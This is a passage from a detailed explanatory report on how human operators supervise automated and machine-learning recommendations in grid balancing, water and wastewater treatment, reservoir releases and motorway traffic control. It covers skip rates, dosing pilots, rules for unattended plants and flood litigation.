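Exclusions make a large difference to the result. The headline rate leaves out actions taken to manage the network and units that need more than half an hour's notice. In figures from NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) for the same set of decisions, the volume passed over equals about 64% of accepted volume with no exclusions and 40% with the headline exclusions. It falls to 37% when units that provide mandatory frequency response, the automatic adjustment of output when the grid's frequency moves, are also excluded.

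The formula doesn't include the optimiser's recommendation, so an engineer who follows the recommendation can still cause a skip. For example, a slow power station may offer a low price for one half-hour but need to start changing its output in the half-hour before, when its price is higher. The optimiser may choose it because it costs least over the whole period, but the five-minute calculation still records a skip at the start. An engineer can also override a recommendation without causing a skip, for example by swapping a recommended battery for another at the same price.

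### Why the control room passes over cheaper units

Network limits are the most familiar reason for skipping a cheaper unit. Units also differ in how much they relieve a given limit. If one unit at £60/MWh takes a full megawatt off a line for each megawatt of change, and another at £40/MWh takes off half a megawatt, then relieving the line by 100 MW costs £6,000 an hour with the first and £8,000 with the second. The engineer should therefore choose the first unit, although its price per MWh is higher. NESO's separate method for measuring skips behind network limits assumes that all units are equally effective, so it would count this choice as a skip.

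Reserve duties have a similar effect, because a battery held in reserve isn't free for routine balancing. Missing data is another cause. Under the rule that applied until 2026, a battery's owner declared the power it could sustain for 30 minutes, so 20 MWh of stored energy appeared as 40 MW and the control room couldn't tell how long the battery would last. Grid Code change GC0166 requires owners to declare the energy they can deliver or absorb. According to NESO's *Skip rates*, they had until 5 November 2026 to comply.

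Time matters too, because instructing many small units by hand takes longer than instructing a few large ones. NESO listed this as a possible cause in January 2026 but did not rate it separately when it finished its root-cause analysis in April.

That analysis tested 25 hypotheses using correlations, predictive models and methods meant to separate cause from coincidence. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* generally rates an effect as strong if it moves the skip rate by more than two percentage points or accounts for more than 5% of the volume concerned. It rates an effect as weak if it moves the rate by less than half a percentage point or accounts for less than 1% of the volume.

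| Rating | Main causes tested |
|---|---|
| Strong | Frequency response duties; reserve contracts; the split of volume between zones |
| Moderate | Wind forecast errors; the older algorithm's advice; the platform's own characteristics; failed communication links; capacity held back before the peak |
| Weak | Demand forecast errors; ramp rates; difficult system conditions; individual engineers' decisions |

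The first two strong causes are largely measurement errors, because the method counted units as available when they had other duties. The split between zones is a real inefficiency. If the battery zone's target is too low, a battery at £80 stays idle while a gas plant in another zone runs at £90. This can happen even if the engineer on the battery desk accepts every recommendation. NESO intends to drop the zones eventually, but it first has to stop exchanging data between the old and new systems.

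Better demand forecasts would probably do little to reduce the skip rate, since errors in the day-ahead forecast and in the last hour's prediction both had a weak effect. Some ratings changed between January and April. The effect of creating extra reserve went from moderate to weak after closer modelling suggested that the initial correlation was spurious, and the effect of replacing energy from wind farms that NESO had turned down went from weak to moderate.

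The weak rating for individual decisions doesn't rule out a larger effect from engineers' choices. The analysis found little relationship between skips and an engineer's total experience. It found a moderate one for engineers with few shifts in the data, but the weather on a handful of shifts can produce an extreme average. Comparing engineers with each other also can't detect a habit they all share. If they all hold batteries back before the evening peak, the effect is counted under "maintaining headroom", which NESO rated moderate.

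### The record since January 2025

Skip rates fell sharply between early 2025 and early 2026. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) gives the January to May figures, and NESO's monthly report gives the July figures.

| | January | February | March | April | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% | 42% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% | 39% |

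Kirk Wilson and colleagues credit better control room tools for the improvement. The tools did improve, but NESO also added a round-the-clock battery dispatch engineer in 2025. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) also points to new rules from November 2025 on how batteries communicate their availability. The monthly rates don't show how much each change contributed.

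The rate then rose to 35% in June and 39% in July 2026. The average for the first half of the year was 31%, just above the 30% target that Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, had set in *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026). Summer alone doesn't explain the rise, because the 2025 rate was about as high in January as in July. NESO says the rate rose because engineers committed slower plants early to be sure of having enough power, kept batteries back for flexibility, and then needed the batteries less than expected.

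NESO also mentions periods of low or negative prices, but that part of its explanation is weaker. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) counts 28 hours of negative day-ahead prices from June to August, or about nine a month, slightly fewer than earlier in the year.

### Did batteries fare better or worse?

Three accounts of battery skip rates seem to contradict each other. The UK government's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. Kirk Wilson and colleagues say the rate was constant during 2026. Modo Energy, which analyses battery markets, says the situation is getting worse.

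| Source | Periods | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | Average battery skip rate | 49% to 38% |
| Kirk Wilson and colleagues | Early months of 2026 | Battery skip rate, month by month | Roughly constant |
| NESO | July 2025 and July 2026 | Battery bids and offers | About 44% in both |
| Modo Energy | June to August, 2025 and 2026 | Battery offers | Volume offered more than doubled; volume accepted flat |

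The first two accounts are easy to reconcile. The battery rate dropped during 2025 and stayed near its new level through the spring. NESO's volumes for June 2026 give a rate of about 40%, and in July it reached 44%, the same as a year earlier, so the year-on-year improvement had disappeared. A half-year average ending in June barely reflects that rise.

The dispute over the summer depends mostly on whether bids are counted. In July 2025, 138 GWh of battery volume was in merit, meaning cheap enough to belong to the least-cost set, and the control room skipped 61 GWh of it. A year later, 374 GWh was in merit and the control room skipped 166 GWh. The skip rate stayed at about 44%, but the in-merit battery volume NESO used rose from 77 GWh to about 208 GWh. Of that 208 GWh, about 147 GWh came from bids, mostly batteries charging or discharging less, and 61 GWh came from offers, which pay owners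 to discharge. Modo Energy looks at offers and found no growth in their accepted volume, which can be true even if NESO used far more battery volume overall.

The definitions probably differ as well. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* (2026) says that NESO took 5% of in-merit battery offers in August, whereas NESO's own July figures imply that it took 55%. The rate is unlikely to have fallen that far in one month. More plausibly, Modo Energy counts offers as in merit that NESO's method excludes or doesn't need. On 25 June, NESO was also due to change how it calculates available battery volume, so comparisons across that date need care.

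### Lost revenue, consumer cost and security

Battery owners have complained about skips for years. A trade body's open letter put the average skip rate for large batteries at 80% between November 2022 and May 2023, under an older definition (Energy-Storage.news, *UK*, 2023). In September 2024, developers including Zenobē and Field wrote that skips were "holding back investment and driving up consumer bills" (Green, *UK’s Electricity System Operator ‘underusing’ battery storage to solve network constraints*, 2024). Modo Energy's figures for 2026 support the complaint about revenue. Batteries earned an annualised £64,000 per megawatt in summer 2026, the same as in summer 2025, although gas prices were about 50% higher. In August 2026 their income from the Balancing Mechanism was the lowest on record, while their wholesale income was the highest since September 2021.

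The cost to consumers is smaller than the skip rate suggests, because consumers lose only the difference in price between the skipped unit and its replacement. NESO put this at about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5% of what it spent on energy balancing in the mechanism. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025), a review that NESO commissioned, reproduced the calculation exactly but did not check the underlying data showing which units were in merit. The figure is probably too high for the skips it covers, since it assumes perfect foresight and lets a battery sell the same stored energy in successive five-minute periods. It leaves out skips behind network limits, as well as the longer-term cost that developers argue will arise if poor revenue discourages investment in batteries that would later cut costs.

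NESO defends its skip rate on grounds of security and complexity. Dyke (2026), in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, argues that engineers have to weigh network conditions and which units are available as well as price, and that no single change will remove the remaining skips. NESO estimates that the rate can't fall below about 21% under the current method. This limits what any target can achieve, but it doesn't explain why batteries are skipped more often than gas plants. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the skip rate for large gas plants fell from 38% to 26%, while the battery rate stayed at 44%. Owners had asked for equal rates across technologies. Dyke declined to set separate targets but promised to investigate outliers.

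Skipping a cheaper unit behind a network limit sometimes saves money. Suppose a region can't export all its power, and NESO needs to remove 50 MWh in one half-hour. A battery's owner asks £10 per megawatt-hour to stop discharging and a wind farm's owner asks £30 to turn down, so the battery would cost £500 and the wind farm £1,500. But the battery still holds its charge, and its owner can schedule the same 50 MWh for the next half-hour. If NESO has to pay the owner four times in a row, the battery costs £2,000, more than the wind farm. NESO calls this repetitive re-trading and estimates that it added between £58 million and £98 million to costs in 2025, well above its estimate for ordinary skips.

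An engineer who sees the pattern and turns down the wind farm first is deliberately rejecting the cheapest action, and NESO records a skip. This is probably the clearest published example of a good decision being counted against the control room. But NESO says that its engineers handle these cases inconsistently, which makes it hard for owners to plan. In autumn 2026 it consulted on options that included turning down generation before storage behind such limits. Such a rule would take the choice away from engineers and prevent some cheap battery actions that would have caused no trouble.

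### Approval at PJM and manual dispatch at CAISO

PJM's dispatchers approve the instructions for power stations as a complete set. Every few minutes, the real-time optimiser calculates a set for each of several assumptions about demand, and a dispatcher approves one before PJM sends it to the plants. Until then, plants follow the last approved set. Dispatchers can compare the alternatives, as operators in the Netherlands can with TenneT's GridOptions tool. But a dispatcher who objects to one plant's instruction can't fix it by choosing a set based on a different level of demand, and has to change an input or call the plant.

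The dispatcher's choice also affects prices, because the approved solution is used to calculate them. Approving a solution that shows a shortage of reserves raises prices steeply. PJM's independent market monitor has long urged PJM to define when dispatchers should approve a solution, to limit their discretion. A count of unapproved solutions would measure overrides better than the skip rate does, but it would still include many that dispatchers passed over only because a newer one had arrived.

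At CAISO, five-minute dispatch instructions go out without operators approving each one. Operators can adjust the demand forecast or use exceptional dispatch, a manual instruction outside the market's solution, to start a plant, keep it running or change its output. Common reasons include voltage support, transmission outages, ramping capacity, uncertainty about demand and limits in the market software. Another is plant testing, which does not involve disagreement with the optimiser. CAISO reports the reasons to FERC, and energy from exceptional dispatch has usually been less than 1% of load.

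That percentage is much smaller than a British skip rate of 39%, but the two have different denominators. The 241 GWh that NESO skipped in July 2026 averages 324 MW, or between 1% and 2.5% of demand, which ranged from 12,900 to 31,000 MW. CAISO's figure also leaves out the large forecast adjustments that its operators make before the optimiser runs, so a low volume of manual dispatch doesn't mean that they rarely intervene.

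### What the records reveal about judgement

A recorded reason is more informative than a price comparison if the categories are narrow enough. In early 2023, NESO's predecessor reported that only 0.3% to 0.4% of its actions were out of price order without a reason code. The trade body's 80% figure for batteries covers the same months. Market participants objected that broad reasons such as "frequency" also covered slow decisions and inefficient processes. Someone other than the engineer who recorded the reason still has to check whether it was a good one.

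The published data also leaves out decisions made earlier in the process. If an engineer starts a gas plant hours ahead to be safe, the extra power can remove the need for batteries before the skip calculation begins. NESO acknowledges that the measure excludes many such decisions.

Outcomes are also hard to interpret. NESO reported no significant frequency deviations in July 2026, alongside its 39% skip rate. Careful engineers would achieve this, but overcautious ones would too, at greater cost. NESO withheld the frequency figures for June pending a law firm's investigation into whistleblowers' allegations. According to *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat*, by the British energy regulator Ofgem, that investigation covers both operational decisions and record-keeping, so the quality of the control room's logs is also in question.

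A reviewer judging the engineers' decisions would need the recommended instructions, the instructions the engineer sent, the reason given at the time and the information on the screen at that moment. In November 2023 market participants asked NESO to publish which instructions came from the optimiser and which were manual. NESO replied that the systems hold confidential data and that it would consult internally. It now plans a control room role that would log key decisions and the reasons for them. A project listed by the Energy Networks Association is exploring statistical and AI methods for explaining dispatch.

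With such a log, NESO could rerun the optimiser on past cases and work out what each rejected instruction would have saved. Where an engineer rejected an instruction on security grounds, reviewers could run contingency analysis on the recommended dispatch to see whether the concern was justified.

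## Using recommendations in water treatment, wastewater and reservoirs

Operators of water and wastewater plants often wait hours to see the effect of a new setpoint, whereas a dispatcher who rejects a bad instruction sees the grid respond within minutes. At a wastewater plant in Wilmington, Delaware, laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days, according to *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, a Wastewater Digest article by two engineers at the consultancy Jacobs. Operators there had long used high chlorine doses as a precaution.

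The instruments are also less reliable than a grid's meters. Probes sit in dirty water, where grease and bacterial growth coat them and make their readings drift. Crews are small, and for one category of plant, the Florida Department of Environmental Protection requires an operator at the smallest sites for only an hour each weekday, plus one visit each weekend. Mistakes can directly harm people's health, because too little disinfectant lets live bacteria and viruses through.

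All of this gives operators reason to run plants cautiously, which uses a lot of chemicals and electricity. Suppliers therefore sell machine learning to treatment plants mainly as a way to use less of both, and operators have to judge whether each proposed saving is safe.

### Checking a lower dose before accepting it

Suppose a drinking-water plant adds 30 mg/L of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that they settle or stick in the filters. A machine-learning tool in advisory mode recommends 24 mg/L. The plant's fixed limits keep the dose from going below 22 mg/L or changing by more than 2 mg/L per hour. Dosed water takes four hours to reach the instrument that shows how well the treatment worked.

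The recommended dose is above the floor, and the operator can reach it in three steps. If the operator takes these steps an hour apart, starting at 08:00, the dose is down to 24 mg/L by 10:00. But the first reading to reflect any reduction arrives at noon, so the limits allow the whole change before anyone has seen its effect.

Suppose the water needs 27 mg/L that day. At 13:00, when water dosed at 26 mg/L reaches the instrument, the operator sees that the dose is too low and starts raising it under the same hourly limit.

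| Time | Dose being added | Dose behind the current reading |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 28 mg/L | 30 mg/L |
| 09:00 | 26 mg/L | 30 mg/L |
| 10:00 | 24 mg/L | 30 mg/L |
| 12:00 | 24 mg/L | 28 mg/L |
| 13:00 (override) | 26 mg/L | 26 mg/L |
| 14:00 | 28 mg/L | 24 mg/L |
| 17:00 | 28 mg/L | 26 mg/L |
| 18:00 | 28 mg/L | 28 mg/L |

The plant underdoses for five hours, from 09:00 to 14:00. If it treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour, 4,000 cubic metres of underdosed water are already past the dosing point when the operator intervenes. The override has no effect on that water, so the operator has to keep it from customers by other means, such as stopping the flow or sending the water to waste. The readings also get worse after the override and do not recover until 18:00. An operator who forgets the delay may conclude that the correction failed and add far too much.

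A more careful operator would wait for each reading before taking the next step. The dose would then reach 24 mg/L at 16:00 instead of 10:00, and the plant would use an extra 18 kg of coagulant, as much as the 24 mg/L dose saves in three hours. If the water needed 27 mg/L, the plant would underdose for four hours, and the dose would never fall below 26 mg/L.

The floor and the hourly limit don't take account of the day's conditions, so the operator has to check those conditions separately. The readings that feed the model should agree with a recent hand sample, and the raw water should resemble the water in the training data, which it may not after a storm. The operator also needs to know whether any tank or filter is out of service. It helps to decide in advance what reading at noon would be reason to reverse the change, and to tell the next shift if it starts before noon.

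### Chemical dosing at full scale

The most detailed public account of such a tool is *Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin*, by Johnson, Yang and colleagues. It describes four pilots of ODIN, a system that Jacobs and its partners tested at American wastewater plants, all in advisory mode. At Durham in Oregon, ODIN recommends a dose of alum, which removes phosphorus from the water early in treatment. At Tacoma in Washington, it recommends alum and polymer doses. The other two pilots, at Agua Nueva in Arizona and AlexRenew in Virginia, cover aeration and storage.

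ODIN is built around a mechanistic model, which calculates the plant's biology and chemistry from known equations and involves no machine learning. This model works as a soft sensor, a calculated substitute for an instrument the plant doesn't have. Bacteria use more oxygen when more pollution arrives, so the model can use the air supplied and the oxygen left in the water to work out how much pollution came in. A machine-learning forecaster then predicts flow and pollution for the next 24 hours. A second machine-learning model approximates the mechanistic one but runs faster, so an optimiser can try many settings and recommend the best.

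The designers wanted errors at Durham to be consistently within 20%. From January 2023 to February 2024, the soft sensor's estimate of phosphorus was off by 18% on average. The forecaster, which they scored only from October 2023, was off by 22%. Johnson and colleagues consider the soft sensor probably good enough for real-time control, but an average of 18% with a wide spread means that many individual estimates missed the target. The figures come from rerunning the latest models on past data, without access to future data, rather than from the doses that operators used.

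ODIN checks its soft sensor's estimates against laboratory measurements and issues a warning when the difference falls outside a 95% confidence interval. Outside a 99% interval, it raises an alarm, which means that nobody should use the estimate for a recommendation. The check was not yet live at Durham, but on the past data it would have produced warnings in February and November 2023 and alarms in October and November.

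Operators at Durham type any dose they accept into SCADA by hand. Yang, Johnson, Lesnik and colleagues (2024), in *WRF 5121 Final Report Overview*, say that ODIN has no direct control at three of the pilots because of cybersecurity concerns, so operators there get its recommendations in a daily email or on a web page. Keeping recommendations separate from the controls also protects the plant against a bad recommendation, but it makes more work for operators, and a setpoint that changes once a day can't follow a load that changes every hour.

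Chlorine needs faster corrections. At the Nansemond wastewater plant in Virginia, the effect of a dose shows up about 30 minutes later. Black & Veatch's *A Hybrid Intelligent Control System to Optimize Chlorination Processes* (2024) sets out a controller for the plant that starts from a standard decay formula:

chlorine left after time t = starting dose × [x × e^(−k₁t) + (1 − x) × e^(−k₂t)]

Here x is the share of the chlorine that decays at the rate k₁, and the rest decays at the rate k₂. Suppose half decays at a rate of 4 per hour and half at 0.4 per hour. After half an hour, 48% remains, so a plant has to start with about 5.2 mg/L to end with 2.5 mg/L. The engineers refit the formula every day to the previous two weeks of data, but it still made regular errors.

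Their machine-learning model predicts only the formula's errors. If it expects the formula to be 0.6 mg/L too low, the controller adds 5.8 mg/L. In test data, the better of the two models they tried was off by 0.33 mg/L on average. The other reacted slightly late to sudden peaks and dips, such as those in the early morning. An average error doesn't show this delay, but a late correction leads to underdosing when demand for chlorine is rising.

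Black & Veatch had not yet deployed the controller when it described these tests. The engineering firm Carollo is involved in another project that would let machine learning adjust disinfectant in real time. The plan is to run the tool on live data without affecting the plant (shadow running) before moving to automatic control under an operator's supervision.

### How often operators follow the advice

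Jacobs has deployed dosing and aeration models more widely and publishes how often operators use them. *Utilizing Intelligent O&M to Harness Machine Learning* (Registe and Rickermann, 2024) reports use above 70% at Agua Nueva and Wilmington, where the models recommend disinfectant doses. *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models* (Martinez, Registe and Rickermann, 2025) covers 15 models at eight water and wastewater plants. Operators had carried out 54% of all recommendations, and Jacobs estimated the savings at $1.5 million.

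Rates at individual sites vary much more. All the savings in this table are Jacobs's own figures.

| Site and task | Recommendations used | Saving according to Jacobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pima County, Arizona: disinfection | Nearly 100% | 49% less chemical |
| Wilmington, Delaware: disinfection | Over 70% | 20%, about $250,000 a year |
| Vancouver, Washington: polymer for drying sludge | Rose above 70% | 10% less polymer |
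| Tucson, Arizona: aeration, 2022 to 2024 | 65% | 15–20% less power |
| Woonsocket, Rhode Island: phosphorus removal | About 40% at first | 15% less ferric chloride |

Some of the savings probably have other causes. If Woonsocket's operators had followed only 40% of the recommendations throughout, those recommendations would have had to cut the dose by an average of 37.5% to reduce it by 15% overall. More likely, use of the tool increased, the plant needed less chemical for another reason, or operators began to choose lower doses themselves. To separate these causes, a plant would need a comparison, such as alternating weeks with and without the tool.

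There is a similar doubt about a model for polymer dosing. A neural network predicts how dry the sludge will be, and an optimiser looks for the smallest polymer dose that keeps it dry enough. On past data, this reduced the dose by 2.6% on average. After the model went live in May 2023, Jacobs estimated a saving of 5%, even though operators presumably rejected some of its advice, so something besides the model may have contributed.

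Use rates are also a poor measure of operators' judgement. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 are to leave the dose almost unchanged. An operator who accepts those 60 and rejects the other 40 has a use rate of 60%, but the tool has had almost no effect. Another operator who accepts all 100, including five that are unsafe, has a use rate of 100% but has shown automation bias in accepting those five.

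The Pima County aeration figures show how much the period matters. The Wastewater Digest article gives an acceptance rate of 90% alongside savings from the first month. The 65% for Tucson, which is in Pima County, covers more than two years. If both figures describe the same model, use fell after the first month, which would contradict the article's account of trust growing over time. Neither source explains the difference.

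Jacobs also reports perfect compliance with the discharge permit at the Pima County disinfection site. This is better evidence of safety than the use rate, but still indirect. A plant can meet its permit with almost no margin left, and the compliance record doesn't show how many bad recommendations the operators caught. To find that out, the plant would need to log operators' decisions and reasons, as NESO plans to do, and match them to the laboratory results that followed.

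Operators may accept more advice when they can choose the tool's goal. Operators at the Woodland-Davis Clean Water Agency in California asked for and received two versions of the optimisation. One is set to a target cloudiness, and the other to the volume of water each filter can treat before it needs cleaning. An operator who disagrees with the goal can now change it instead of repeatedly rejecting recommendations.

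### Aeration, with and without an operator in between

Wastewater plants blow air into tanks so that bacteria can break down organic matter and ammonia. Too little air leaves ammonia in the water, and too much wastes electricity. The operator usually sets a target for dissolved oxygen, and a controller adjusts the air valves to maintain it.

At Agua Nueva, ODIN recommends an oxygen setpoint twice a day. Two errors there show why an operator can't settle a disagreement between a model and an instrument by always trusting the same one. In October and November 2023, the model's estimate of the solids in one tank drifted away from the measurements, which were correct. The model assumed that a shared sludge pump drew equally from that tank and its neighbour. When staff took the neighbouring tank out of service, the pump drew only from the remaining tank, but the model still counted half the flow.

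In the other case, the plant's ammonia probe read consistently higher than the soft sensor. Staff had been calibrating the probe against a test kit that read too high because of sulphide in the wastewater, so the probe looked accurate whenever they checked it. Once the laboratory corrected for sulphide, the probe's readings were much closer to the model's. The mechanistic model helped because it tracks the total amount of each substance through the plant, whereas a model trained only on the probe's past readings would probably have learned to reproduce its error.

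The Eastern Municipal Water District in southern California has gone further and lets machine learning adjust the air automatically. Rockwell Automation's *EMWD Uses Technology to Meet Sustainability Goals* describes a pilot at the San Jacinto Valley plant, which treats about 7 million gallons a day. The old controller used a fixed formula (PID) based on the gap between the measured oxygen level and its target, so it reacted only after the level had changed. Operators usually had to adjust the controller by hand every day. The new system predicts oxygen demand from the flow and the ammonia load and changes the controller's response before the oxygen level drifts far.

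The district ran the old control for one month and the new control for the next. According to Rockwell Automation, which supplied the system, the plant used up to 31% less air and the treated water contained less ammonia. The district's manager expected to save 960 kWh a day from better control and another 1,370 kWh from a lower oxygen target, together worth about $102,000 a year.

These savings are plausible. If oxygen swings by 1 mg/L on either side of its target and must stay above 1 mg/L, the target has to be at least 2 mg/L. If better control halves the swing, the target can drop to 1.5 mg/L. But 31% is the largest reduction, not the average, and flow, temperature or pollution may have differed between the two months. Switching between the controllers every few days would have been a fairer test.

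The supplier's account also omits what an operator would most want to know: which alarms the system has, how an operator takes over, and what the controller does if the ammonia reading fails. Operators who once corrected the airflow every day now have much less practice at it. Ekster describes another Californian plant, at Chico, that has upgraded its automatic aeration with machine learning and model-predictive control, in which an optimiser repeatedly forecasts the process and recalculates its next moves.

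### Rules for plants that run unattended

Automatic control lets a plant run with nobody on site, and American regulators had rules for this before machine learning arrived. Many states draw on the Ten States Standards, which public health officials from ten states and Ontario write. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) includes a policy statement on unattended plants that treat surface water for drinking. A 2022 edition is current, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*. The statement is guidance, and each state decides what to require.

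Under the 2012 statement, the owner should start with an engineering report that identifies every critical function and its alarms. Any major alarm must shut the plant down automatically, and the plant must not restart by itself. For minor alarms, the control system must be able to respond and adjust. Operators must be able to run all equipment and treatment processes manually.

Shutting down a drinking water plant is a sensible response because treated water can be stored. The statement requires enough treated water to meet demand while the plant is stopped. The stored water must also give the disinfectant enough contact with microbes, which engineers measure by multiplying the disinfectant's concentration by the contact time. For example, 1 mg/L of chlorine for 30 minutes gives 30 mg·min/L. A wastewater plant can't stay shut down for long because sewage keeps arriving, so its automatic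 controls need a safe setting to fall back on.

The staffing rules require a certified operator to be on standby at all times so that someone can take over. The operator must be able to control the plant remotely and be close enough to reach it in a reasonable time. An operator must also visit at least once a day, and staff must check the communication and control systems every week.

Before the plant can run unattended, the owner must show that the system works over a trial of at least six months with a certified operator on duty. The trial must include challenge tests of every critical component, in which staff deliberately create a fault or a false reading and check that the system responds. The final plan must address every problem and alarm that came up.

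Six months may be too short for a machine-learning tool, because raw water and treatment change with the seasons. At Durham, for example, a trial from March to August 2023 would have ended before ODIN's first alarm in October. The policy statement doesn't mention machine learning, so its minimum doesn't account for the range of conditions in a model's training data. A full year would be a better minimum for a learned controller.

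State rules are similar. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Section 604.125 Automatic Equipment* allows automatic shutdown if staff restart the process manually, but also allows automatic startup at plants that treat only groundwater in enclosed equipment. The *Wisconsin Administrative Code* requires manual override of all treatment functions, daily visits and an alarm when a chemical feed leaves its desired range. In the dosing example, this alarm would not sound at 24 mg/L, because that dose is above the floor even on a day when the water needs 27 mg/L.

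Massachusetts requires a certified operator to be present at all times unless the state grants an exemption, typically for approved automation, according to MassDEP's *Certified Operator Staffing Requirements*. TPO magazine's *Advanced Instruments, an Expert Staff* (2023) describes a drinking-water plant there that showed at start-up that it could run automatically overnight. Its chemical pumps adjust to the measured water flow, so a failed flowmeter could cause a wrong dose. The plant's engineers installed a switch that lets staff use the total from four filter meters when the meter for the combined flow fails. The switch uses no machine learning, and it lets an operator replace a bad input while the rest of the automation keeps running.

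### Storing wastewater before a storm

AlexRenew, a wastewater plant in Alexandria, Virginia, has a tank that holds back part of the flow so that nitrogen reaches the bacteria at a steadier rate. To keep that rate steady, the flow has to rise when the nitrogen concentration falls. If the flow stayed at 4,000 cubic metres an hour while the concentration fell from 40 to 25 grams per cubic metre, the nitrogen load would fall from 160 to 100 kg an hour, so the operator would have to release more water from the tank.

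ODIN forecasts flow and nitrogen, and its optimiser recommends three flow setpoints for the next 24 hours. Johnson and colleagues calculated that following these setpoints would reduce the standard deviation of the nitrogen load by about 21%, from 1,350 to 1,061 kg a day. They compared a calculated result with how operators ran the plant, and in practice operators may have good reasons to depart from the setpoints. Staff had already added one condition, that the tank should be emptied once a day.

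The flow forecast failed in several ways within two weeks in January. On the 26th it showed a large peak because the weather forecast predicted heavy rain that never fell. On the 28th the rain forecast was accurate, but the model underestimated the flow from an extreme storm. Probable errors in the flow measurements on the 22nd and 31st also led to poor forecasts on the following days.

An operator would need a different response to each problem. The operator could have spotted the false alarm on the 26th by comparing the rain forecast with radar. On the 28th, the operator would have had to know that the model tends to underestimate extreme storms, and to leave extra room in the tank. The operator would need to remove a faulty flow reading before the model uses it.

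### Wivenhoe Dam and the use of rain forecasts

How much room a large reservoir leaves for a storm can affect a whole city. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, stores drinking water and holds back floods. Releasing water before a storm makes room for the flood, but if the rain doesn't come, the city loses part of its supply and the release may have flooded bridges unnecessarily. In January 2011, extreme rain filled the reservoir so quickly that engineers had to release a large volume to protect the dam. That water joined high flows from rivers downstream and flooded large parts of Brisbane and Ipswich.

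The flood engineers at Wivenhoe had rain forecasts, computer models of the river and a written manual, but no machine learning. The manual ranked their aims, with dam safety first, protecting urban areas second and keeping bridges open last.

A sporting goods shop brought a class action on behalf of about 6,500 people and businesses. It argued that the engineers should have used the forecasts to release water days earlier, but had based releases on rain that had already fallen and given the bridges too much priority over the city. In November 2019 the trial judge found the operators negligent. He assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, which owned the dam, 30% to SunWater, which employed the senior flood engineer, and 20% to the State of Queensland. *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (Ford and Gardner, 2021) puts the compensation at about A$800 million.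 SunWater and the state settled their half of the claim, according to *Current Stage of Case*, a timeline from the litigation funder IMF Bentham.

Seqwater appealed and won. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the manual required the engineers to take forecast rain into account, not only rain that had already fallen. But it rejected the trial judge's view of how they had to use the forecast.

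The manual based the release strategy on the reservoir's predicted level. The trial judge held that engineers must predict this level as if they would release no water. Suppose the reservoir is at 67 metres, the forecast rain would raise it by 2 metres with the gates shut, and the current releases would offset 1 metre of that. The predicted level is 69 metres under the judge's reading and 68 metres if the engineers count the releases. If larger releases start at a predicted 68.5 metres, the engineers would increase releases under the judge's reading but not if they count the current releases. The appeal judges held that engineers could count the releases, so the findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January failed.

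The court also applied a more lenient legal test. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if its action was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The engineers had followed a strategy set by the senior engineer, and even a departure from the manual would not automatically have been unreasonable enough to create liability. The flood victims then lost in the High Court, as Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal* reported.

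The appeal did not decide whether earlier releases would have been the better choice, which is a separate question from whether the action taken was lawful. For operators, the most useful part of the judgment concerns the manual. It required engineers to predict a level but was not clear enough about whether the prediction should include their own releases, and this was still being disputed in court ten years later.

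### Forecast-informed releases at Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino in northern California shows how a reservoir can use forecasts under a more explicit rule. For decades, a fixed seasonal limit kept part of the lake empty every winter to hold floodwater, regardless of the forecast. Storms in December 2012 raised the lake above that limit, and the US Army Corps of Engineers released the extra water as the rule required. The following year was exceptionally dry, and the region badly needed the water that had been released.

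The Corps, the local water agency and researchers then developed forecast-informed reservoir operations. Forecasters use physical models of the weather and the river to produce dozens of possible inflows for the next 15 days. Software calculates how full the lake would get under each one and compares the results with a fixed tolerance for risk. This release rule involves no machine learning.

Suppose that 9 of 60 inflow forecasts (15%) would take the lake above its safe level on a particular day. If the tolerance for that day is 10%, the software recommends releasing enough water to bring the number down to 6. The tolerance is strict for the next few days and looser for the second week, because operators still have time to release water if a storm forecast for that week becomes more likely. The people responsible for the dam make the final decision on the release.

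During a trial in the winter of 2019–20, the Corps allowed operators to keep some water above the old limit when dry weather was forecast. The partners reported that the lake held about 11,000 acre-feet more by the end of winter, or nearly a fifth more than under the old rule. The winter was dry, so the trial was a better test of saving water than of making room for a major flood. The Corps also capped the extra storage, which limited how much water operators would need to release quickly if a forecast was wrong.

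## Supervising automatic speed limits and traffic plans

Speed limits on a busy motorway may need to change every 30 seconds, whereas the operators of Lake Mendocino can take days to decide on a release. Nobody could approve each speed limit change in time, so these systems usually run automatically, as some aeration controllers do. Operators can still approve slower decisions, such as diverting traffic onto city streets, before they take effect.

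Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee, has both kinds. Signs on 67 gantries, about half a mile apart in each direction, show speed limits and lane closures along 17 miles of it. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes how operators in the traffic centre work with them.

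| Control | Who decides | How quickly it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | A learned controller | Signs update every 30 seconds |
| Lane signs | An operator enters the closure and software sets the signs | When drivers reach the signs and merge |
| Signal plans on parallel roads | The tool recommends a plan and the city confirms it | After the city's reply, as traffic shifts |
| Full closure | Operators and other agencies | As drivers upstream see the signs and leave |

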